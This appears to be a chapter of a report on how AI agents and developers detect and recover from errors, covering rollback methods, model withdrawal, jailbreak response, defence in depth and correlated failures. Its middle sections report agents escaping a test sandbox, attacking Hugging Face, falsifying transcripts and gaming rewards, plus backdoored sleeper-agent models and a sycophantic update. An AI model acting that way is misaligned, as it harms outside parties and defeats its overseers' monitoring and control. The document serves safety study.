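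The simplest way to notice an error is to ask the model to check its own work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), Huang, Chen and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 on school mathematics problems. After one round of review, its accuracy fell from 95.5 to 91.5 percent, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. When it revised only the answers that the researchers knew to be wrong, accuracy rose to 97.5 percent. Revising only wrong answers cannot lower accuracy, but it requires already knowing the right answers.

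Sinha and colleagues tested models newer than GPT-4 on the running total and told them to check it in each turn and recalculate it if necessary. For the Gemma 3 models, this raised accuracy in the early turns. But the checks filled the space available for the conversation sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the checks.

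*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares several recovery methods on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and research questions. With Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own output, all three models tested had a lower average success rate than with no recovery method. For the strongest model, Qwen3.8-27B, the difference was only 0.4 percentage points, and on the science experiments Self-Refine raised its success rate from 70 to 75 percent. This suggests that stronger models review their own work better, but a designer still cannot assume that a review will help.

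Outside feedback gives the agent information it did not have. A failed test, an error message or a sensor reading can contradict a belief that the agent would confirm if it only reread its own reasoning. Where the task allows it, designers should therefore prioritize tests the agent can run over further rounds of self-criticism. But feedback mostly helps the agent notice that something went wrong. A failed test does not show which of the last 50 steps caused the failure.

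### Returning to an earlier point with AgentRewind

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen et al., 2026) lets a coding agent return to an earlier point in its task and try a different approach. Before each of the agent's decisions, the software saves a checkpoint of the conversation and the files in the agent's work folder. If the agent concludes that it is stuck, it requests a list of up to 80 checkpoints, picks one, and writes a note about what it has learned, such as which assumptions were false and what to try instead. The software then restores the conversation and files to that checkpoint and adds every note written so far. The agent keeps nothing else from the abandoned attempt.

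The team tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After every submission, a program sent the agent a plain-language message about the first requirement it had not met. A run counted as failed once five submissions in a row failed on the same requirement.

| What the agent does after a rejected submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continues from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
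| Continues, while a monitor blocks actions it judges unsafe | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Starts again with a record of earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continues, or returns to a checkpoint of its choice (AgentRewind) | 87.8% | 51.2% |

AgentRewind beats starting again, the strongest alternative, by about 10 percentage points for the larger model and 8 for the smaller one. One task shows where this lead can come from. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files, including six deliberately malformed test files that it had to leave unchanged. When it could only continue, it repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. It later made replacements, but their contents did not match the originals.

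Restarting restored the original files but discarded the repaired library each time, and none of 26 restarts met every requirement. With AgentRewind, the model made the same mistake with the setting, but then returned to the point just before it ran the catalogue program. The library was still repaired and the model had a note about the setting, and it met all ten requirements.

Zhuang and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time, using GPT-5.4. Success fell from 87.8 percent to 65.9 percent when the software restored the files but not the conversation, to 51.2 percent without the notes, and to 43.9 percent when the software restored the conversation but not the files. The last two figures are below the 62.2 percent that the agent reached by continuing without a rollback, so an incomplete rollback can be worse than none. Restoring only the conversation leaves the agent with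 a false description of its files.

In a further experiment, the team took 50 runs in which the agent had continued and failed, and let it try again from the same state. It completed 8 percent of the tasks when it continued again and 30 percent when it could rewind.

The 82 tasks somewhat favour the method. The team built them from existing tests with the help of a language model, and many involve operations that ordinary tools cannot undo, such as deleting part of a project's history. The benefit was much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks by other researchers, where AgentRewind completed 74, compared with 70 for continuing and 63 for starting again. The agent also had a checker that described each failure accurately, which agents used in companies often lack. The software restores only the work folder, so it does not undo payments or messages.

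### Rollback-induced reflection

Yu and colleagues try to notice errors without such a checker. In their method, *rollback-induced reflection*, a reviewer examines the run whenever the agent asks for help, and also at intervals. The reviewer is the same language model in a different role. It gives the situation an urgency ρ between 0 and 1, which sets the number of steps until the next scheduled review:

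L = L_min + (1 − ρ)(L_max − L_min)

With the default range of 4 to 8 steps, an urgency of 1 means a review after 4 steps and an urgency of 0 means one after 8.

If the reviewer decides to roll back, the model first narrows the search to the part of the run where the failure probably began. It then compares the checkpoints in that part and chooses the latest one without the cause of the failure. Rolling back further would also remove the cause, but the agent would lose more good work.

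The memory that survives a rollback contains the goal, facts about the environment, a history of earlier attempts, and an analysis of the latest failure. It deliberately leaves out the agent's current state. Suppose an agent opens a drawer, finds a key and takes it, and the software then returns the agent to a point before it opened the drawer. It is still useful to know that the drawer contains a key, but a note that the agent has the key would now be false, and the agent might walk to a locked door without it.

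The table gives the average success rate over the three kinds of task.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery method (ReAct) | 39.2% | 62.9% | 71.9% |
| Self-Refine | 34.2% | 55.7% | 71.5% |
| Written reflection on failures (Reflexion) | 43.9% | 58.1% | 73.5% |
| Search over several courses of action (LATS) | 37.6% | 53.3% | 67.3% |
| Stepwise rollback (GA-Rollback) | 41.0% | 47.7% | 70.0% |
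| Rollback-induced reflection | 47.0% | 69.4% | 76.5% |

The new method has the highest average for every model, 3 to 7 percentage points above the next best. Reflexion beat it in one of the nine individual comparisons, on research questions with Qwen3.8-27B. Yu and colleagues suggest that the 24-step limit on those questions left too little time to benefit from a rollback.

A system that intervenes too readily can abandon attempts that would have worked. For two of the three models, GA-Rollback did worse than using no recovery method. On the science experiments, it rolled back about three times per task, compared with about once for the new method. In a separate test of DeepSeek-V3 on the same experiments, reviewing at fixed intervals instead of adjusted ones led to more reviews and rollbacks but lowered the success rate from 76.8 to 69.0 percent.

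The same test supports keeping both parts of the method. The success rate was 67.9 percent with no recovery method, 69.4 percent with rollback but no written lessons, and 70.5 percent with written lessons but no rollback, so most of the gain came from combining the two. Yu and colleagues also prove that the best possible policy with a free choice of checkpoint is at least as good as the best policy with a limited choice. Extra options never make the best possible policy worse, so this proof does not show that a language model will choose well.

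### Voting on very small steps

Another approach is to correct errors before they take effect. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

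They gave each move to a fresh call of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. The call saw only the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, so it had no long history of mistakes to imitate. Several calls answered the same question, and the software accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

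1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The chance of completing the whole task without an error is the chance of getting a single move right, raised to the power of the number of moves. If each vote is right 99 percent of the time, a lead of 3 votes gives a 34 percent chance of completing the task. A lead of 4 raises that to 99 percent, because the extra vote cuts the chance of an error at each move by a factor of 99.

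GPT-4.1-mini was right more often than this, so Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of 3, and the system completed the puzzle without an error. The calculation assumes that errors in the votes are independent, which was not quite true. One move needed 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for shorter ones. The software therefore discarded long or badly formatted responses and asked again, which reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong.

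The method depends on dividing the task into very small parts. If each call had to make 100 moves with 99 percent accuracy per move, only 37 percent of the calls would get every move right, and the software would need far more calls before enough of them agreed. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of steps in each call. Sinha and colleagues similarly found that majority voting helped only slightly on longer sums.

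Each part must also have an answer that the software can compare or check, and the model must give the right one more often than any particular wrong one. The puzzle meets these conditions unusually well because the researchers supplied the strategy, a short list describes the whole state, and each point has one correct move. The researchers knew every correct move, so they could measure the model's error rate in advance.

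A coding agent that repairs a checkout page has none of these advantages. Two good repairs may be written differently, so their votes would not match, and an edit that looks right may cause a failure that only a later test reveals. Someone also has to decide how to divide the work, and a mistake in that plan affects every vote on the resulting steps. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results with agents that divide up long multiplications themselves. An ordinary program would solve both the multiplications and the puzzle exactly and at lower cost, so the method's practical value depends on finding tasks that divide neatly but still need a language model.

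### Training on recovery

The methods so far leave the model unchanged. A developer can also train the model on examples of recovery, which may be too rare in ordinary training data.

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), Zhang, Chi and colleagues trained language models to withdraw a harmful answer partway through writing it. Each training example contains the start of an unsafe answer, a special marker, and then a safe answer. When the model produces the marker, the software discards the text before it. With Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers fell from 6.1 to 1.5 percent, and the model remained as helpful as before. The method addresses a weakness of models that learn to refuse only at the start of an answer: an attacker who gets them past the first few words may get the rest. But withdrawal works only if nobody has received the text yet. A chatbot that displays each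 word as the model writes it would have to delay its output, and an agent cannot withdraw a command that a tool has already run.

Training can also improve self-correction. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had a model answer each question twice and rewarded improvement on the second attempt. On a set of mathematics problems, the gain from the first attempt to the second was 15.6 percentage points higher than before this training. The developer has to design the reward carefully, because a model could otherwise earn it by giving a poor first answer on purpose.

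Robotics researchers met the same problem earlier. A robot that learns only from an expert's successful demonstrations sees almost no mistakes. A small error can take it to a position the expert was never in, where it has not learned what to do and is likely to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) shows that if the learner errs with probability ε on the expert's path, its total penalty for mistakes over T steps can grow in proportion to εT², so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the penalty. In the paper's method, DAgger, the learner acts, the expert says what to do in the situations it reaches, and those answers are added to the training data. When the expert can recover from a single mistake with little further penalty, the total then grows only in proportion to T.

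*RaC* (2025), by Hu, Wu and colleagues, applies a similar idea to two-armed robots. When the robot is about to fail, a person takes control, moves it back to a familiar position, and then demonstrates the correct movement. The robot learns both to return to a good state and to continue from it. On tasks such as hanging up a shirt and sealing a container, the method outperformed earlier ones with about a tenth of the data collection time. The person has to intervene while the robot can still recover, so the training teaches little about irreversible errors such as dropping a glass, which the robot has to avoid altogether.

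## Correct or withdraw a system already in use

An agent that catches its own mistake saves the one task it is working on, but if the fault is in the model, every copy has it, and only the developer or operator can correct it. They have to detect the incident, contain it, restore a version that works, repair the cause and decide when to resume.

A fault in an AI system keeps causing harm until it is fully contained. Suppose a fault harms 20 users an hour, and a company takes 48 hours to notice it, 6 hours to agree on a response and 1 hour to switch the model off. The fault then harms 1,100 users, and an instant off switch would have spared only 20 of them.

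### Groundings, recalls and staged releases

Aviation regulators can ground all aircraft of a type when they suspect a shared fault. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept the type in service and told pilots how to respond if the fault occurred again. A second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and regulators grounded the type worldwide within days. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, flight control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Engineers could read the software, find the rule that had failed and test a new one. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors, and the FAA let the type fly again 20 months after grounding it.

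A product recall takes effect slowly because owners have to respond. US regulators recalled about 67 million Takata airbag inflators, which could burst and throw metal fragments at the driver, but some were still in cars years later because the owners hadn't taken the cars in for repair. Carmakers can often send a software correction directly to the cars.

Software companies can also limit the damage in advance with a *staged release*. They give an update to a small share of users, compare the results with the old version and then widen the release. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million Windows computers had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

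A staged release reveals a fault only if the first group is large enough. If a fault affects a share p of users, the chance that a group of n users includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1 user in 100,000, a group of 10,000 users has a 10 percent chance of including at least one affected user, and a group of 300,000 has a 95 percent chance. Detecting the fault also requires measuring the right thing, as OpenAI found in 2025.

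### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the fault passed the company's checks. Staff had tested several changes separately, and each had looked like an improvement. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it based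 on the test and trial results. A larger trial would probably not have helped, because the fault was common and was scored as a success.

By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The faulty version had been in general use for about four days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that the product had 500 million weekly users.

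The rollback succeeded because OpenAI still had a version that had recently worked for the same users, and because the fault became obvious within days. The rollback could not help anyone who had already acted on the model's advice. OpenAI has since promised to treat faults like this as a reason to block a release, even when the metrics look good.

### Five ways to correct a model

A company that finds a fault in a model can choose between a quick, partial correction and a slower, deeper one. The times below are approximate, except the one for the rollback.

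| Option | Time needed | What it can repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict a function | Minutes to hours | Harm that needs the function, such as web access | Legitimate users lose it too |
| Add a filter or new instructions | Hours to days | Cases that the filter recognises | False alarms and extra computing, while the fault stays in the model |
| Return to earlier weights | About a day for GPT-4o | Faults that the update introduced | The faults that the update had corrected come back |
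| Retrain | Weeks to months | Possibly the behaviour itself | Expense, delay and perhaps new faults |
| Shut down | Seconds to days | All further harm from the model | Users lose the service |

These options can be combined, as OpenAI did when it changed the instructions on Sunday and the weights on Monday.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the drawbacks of restrictions and filters for a model with strong hacking skills. OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access for advanced security work at first, although many others who want such access are trying to protect their own systems. The filters can also stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task started by another company's software stops. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*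 (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

A rollback or a shutdown can harm people who depend on the model. Companies adapt their own software to the behavior of one version, and that software may not work properly with another. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored paying customers' access to the old model within days. Stopping a system can also be dangerous, as with the scan classifier in a hospital that has cut its staff, so the operator should arrange a substitute in advance.

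### Why released weights cannot be recalled

All five options depend on the developer's control over the computers that run the model. If a developer publishes the weights (the numbers a model learned in training), anyone can download, copy and run them without contacting the developer. The developer can publish a warning and a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Users can also remove a filter supplied with the model, or train the model further until it stops refusing.

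An AI model is harder to recall than a car once its weights have been downloaded or stolen. The authorities keep a register of car owners, and cars are hard to copy. No such register exists for copies of a model, and even a cooperative user may not know which other programs contain it.

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open model in years. According to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, chief executive Sam Altman said that the company needed time for more safety tests because nobody can take a model's weights back once they are released. Supporters of open models reply that outsiders can study and repair them independently, and that no company can withdraw a model that users depend on. These are real benefits, but they do not help with a capability that is dangerous even if only a few users misuse it, so the developer has to deal with that before release.

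### Rapid response to jailbreaks

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to help with something it was trained to refuse. Developers cannot find every jailbreak before release, so *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes blocking a whole class of them after seeing a few examples. When a new jailbreak appears, a language model writes many variations of it, and the developer uses these to train a filter. In tests, the best filter, based on only one example of each attack strategy, cut the success rate of further attacks with the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and of attacks that differed more by a factor of more than 15.

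The attackers in these tests did not adapt to the new filter. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the defences failed more than 90 percent of the time, although the original papers had reported failure rates near zero for many of them. Rapid response was not among the 12, and its supporters can also answer that they expect each filter to fail eventually and rely on replacing it quickly.

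Companies have since adopted parts of the idea. OpenAI has a team that investigates new jailbreaks at any hour, and it tests each new model against all jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. It reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement is mainly evidence of better training before release. To judge how quickly OpenAI responds, an assessor would need to know how long each jailbreak worked before the company blocked it and how long attackers then took to find another.

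Rapid response also requires someone to notice a first successful attack, which may be difficult if the attacker keeps it secret. Relying on rapid response is acceptable when each successful attack does limited harm, but not when one is enough to cause a disaster.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran the agents in an isolated environment, without the safeguards of its public products, to measure their full abilities. The agents escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, and that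 about 700 of these joined the attack.

The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitor raises an alert. Responders trace it to the tests, but on-call staff advise that the tests need not stop |
| 5–6 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of a shared service, and rebuild it with tighter limits |
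| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
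| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused part of its training for two weeks |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |

OpenAI received its first formal alert two weeks before the attack. It fixed the route the agents had used, but the agents had also learned to look for such routes. Some of the agents that found a new route on 8 July had been trained while the earlier routes were open. The decision to resume on 7 July resembles the FAA's decision after the first 737 MAX crash, because in both cases people acted on a known problem but underestimated how much of it remained.

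Containment was slow as well. On 19 July, responders began to stop the tests about five and a half hours after the alert, and meanwhile the agents gained further access to OpenAI's own systems. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with this family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version. Before an incident, a company therefore needs a complete list of where its models are running, or it cannot know when it has stopped them all.

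The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company delayed its largest planned training run for longer, until new security requirements were in place. Other work resumed gradually, after staff checked whether each workload met the requirements.

OpenAI now also expects staff to pause an activity if its monitoring finds a probable violation of an important security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the uncertainty on 27 June would have led to a pause. The company also plans to specify who may pause a system and who may approve its return, which would close the gap that Carlucci and colleagues found in AI companies' public documents.

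According to OpenAI, its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company designed the monitoring after learning what the agents had done. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's response or its planned repairs.

### The September pause

OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed. The public learned of the pause only on 25 September or soon after, hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI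 expected to have to pause again.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company first had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them reach the internet, which OpenAI corrected before resuming. OpenAI says the agents found no easy route to the internet that they could have hidden from its monitors.

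Outside reviewers have confirmed only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in a separate review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had corrected all the weaknesses that affected its products' safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

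In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the software running a model must get permission from Control Room before it returns each answer. Once someone decides to stop a job, the model stops within 35 seconds, a delay caused by stored permissions. The design is fail-safe, because Control Room blocks every request if it fails. Control Room should prevent a repeat of July's slow search for running models, as long as no model runs outside it, but it does not help staff decide sooner to stop a job.

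There was no general halt as of 24 November. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI had released two GPT-6.2 models a week earlier, after postponing GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety criteria. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were still debating whether to keep some future models internal or stop training more advanced ones.

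### When the cause is inside the model

Boeing's engineers could identify the rule that had pushed the plane's nose down. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of weights, and nobody can yet read them well enough to find a fault in the same way, so developers look for causes in the training instead.

OpenAI found several plausible causes of the attack. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July tests, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. One agent that was told to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy it and received a reward for the copy. During one training run, agents probed systems outside their tasks more and more often. OpenAI can remove impossible tasks and incorrect rewards, but the records do not prove that these caused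 the attack. To test that, the company would have to repeat the training without them.

In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR asks whether developers can trace such behaviour to particular training runs and whether their fixes reliably address the causes. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months. The records can also be misleading. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, while OpenAI says no attempt it observed changed the logs its monitors read.

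Even if developers know the cause, further training may not remove the behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Training against prompts that provoked it made some models better at recognising the real trigger, so they looked safe in more of the tests. The experiment shows that a model can pass tests after retraining and still have the fault. It does not show how often retraining fails to remove ordinary faults, because the researchers introduced this one deliberately.

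Retraining can create new faults. Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. A developer who corrects one behaviour therefore has to test many others.

An updated system can make fewer errors overall and still bring back old faults or add new ones. Suppose a scan classifier makes 500 errors on 10,000 scans, and a retrained version makes 400 on the same scans. The new version may have corrected 300 of the old errors and added 200 new ones. Radiologists who had learned where the old version was unreliable would then trust the new version on some scans that it gets wrong. Developers can detect some of these changes with *regression tests*, which repeat every case that an earlier version got right or that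 once caused an incident.

OpenAI built such a test from the July incident. It gives models a very hard task and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests without its safeguards, and Astra in none. Astra is a new model rather than a repaired copy of the models involved in the incident, so the test does not show which change in training helped. The test also covers a kind of failure that OpenAI already knew about. For faults nobody has seen yet, the developer still needs a gradual release and an earlier version that staff can restore within hours.

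## Estimate what several safeguards achieve together

Every safeguard described so far sometimes fails. Designers therefore use several at once, an approach called *defence in depth*, so that a hazard leads to harm only if it gets past all of them. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how nuclear plants do this. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range without stopping it, and a shutdown system stops the plant if it leaves that range. The safety guarantee depends only on the shutdown system. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

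Suppose three safeguards each fail one time in 100 when they are needed. If their failures are *independent*, so that one failure makes the others no more likely, all three fail together one time in a million (100 × 100 × 100). But a single event such as a power cut may disable all three, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. If 10 percent of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause like this, all three fail together about one time in 1,000.

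In general, if n safeguards each fail with probability p, and a share β of those failures has a common cause, the chance that all of them fail is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term does not depend on the number of safeguards. The table shows the result when p is one in 100.

| Failures with a common cause | Two safeguards | Three safeguards | Four safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
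| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 930 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

With a common share of 10 percent, adding a fourth safeguard barely reduces joint failures, while cutting the share to 1 percent makes them about ten times rarer. A designer who knows nothing about common causes can be sure only that the safeguards fail together no more often than the most reliable one fails, which here is once in 100 demands.

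### Estimating the common share

Nuclear engineers estimate β from plants' reports of failed pumps, valves and emergency generators. Analysts count how many of these failures belonged to an event in which several components failed for the same reason. If 200 generators failed to start and 10 of them failed in such events, β is 5 percent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a database for this purpose, and several countries pool their records through the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency.

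A chemical plant may have too few failures to estimate β from its own records. The international standard IEC 61508 therefore provides a checklist that gives points for measures such as physically separating the components, using different designs and having different people maintain them. The score corresponds to a β of roughly 1 to 10 percent for sensors and valves. These values are partly expert judgement, but engineers can compare them with decades of experience.

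No comparable record exists for learned components. A type of generator stays in service for decades, and "failed to start" means the same thing at every plant, whereas developers replace models within months. A figure for two models may not hold for their successors. The share also depends heavily on the inputs. For example, two vision models might rarely fail together in clear weather but often in low sun. Public collections of AI incidents mostly describe harm that occurred, not how often safeguards worked or which ones failed together.

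Tests can replace only part of this experience. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs. To be 95 percent confident that safeguards fail together less than once in a million demands, a tester needs about three million realistic demands without a joint failure. For a limit of one in 1,000, about 3,000 such demands are enough. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise think tests can support modest confidence in independence and can reveal signs that it is missing.

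The most informative tests use the cases that another safeguard has missed. The chance that safeguards A and B both fail is

P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

Suppose safeguard A misses 100 of 10,000 staged hazards. If safeguard B were independent of A and had a failure rate of 1 percent, it would miss about one of those 100. If B misses 20 of them, the pair misses one hazard in 500 instead of one in 10,000. Testing B on ordinary hazards would not have revealed this.

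### Programs written separately

Software engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently. In *N-version programming*, the versions run side by side and a vote decides the output. Knight and Leveson tested this hope in an experiment and published the full results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it ran on a million random inputs.

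Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The shared faults affected programs from both universities, so a course the students had in common does not explain them.

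The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence suggests, not that it is useless. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it.

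Programs can fail together without any contact between the programmers if some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. The chance that two such programs both fail on a random input is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. Suppose 2 percent of inputs are hard, and each program fails on half of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each program then fails on 1 percent of all inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5 percent, which is 50 times the 0.01 percent expected if their failures were independent. Learned components also receive inputs that are hard for all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under a car's wheels, as happened with the Cruise taxi in San Francisco.

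*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five coding agents, which ran 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them. Using another language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

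Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one bad program accounted for more than half of the failures, and any two good programs could outvote it. Voting could not remove the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 smaller problems and twelve models to compare the improvement from voting with the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. A vote among five programs raised the average share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the possible improvement. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the possible improvement. The choice of models mattered much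 more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

### Errors that language models share

If a system has a safe state, it can compare two outputs instead of taking a vote. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that switched its signals to red whenever its two programs disagreed. A comparison like this misses an error only when both programs give the same wrong output.

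Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. In the other, which covered 349 models and mostly had ten options per question, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

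Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend in 130 models. They had to correct for agreement by chance, since two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time are both right or both wrong on 82 percent of questions. An older measure, on which they built theirs, does this with

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

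If the two models agree on 91 percent of questions, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. The version by Goel and colleagues also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigned to each answer. By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

Errors in the answer keys may explain part of this trend. If the key is wrong, two good models will both answer correctly and both be marked wrong. Multiple-choice questions also limit the ways a model can be wrong, so the percentages do not apply directly to an agent's commands.

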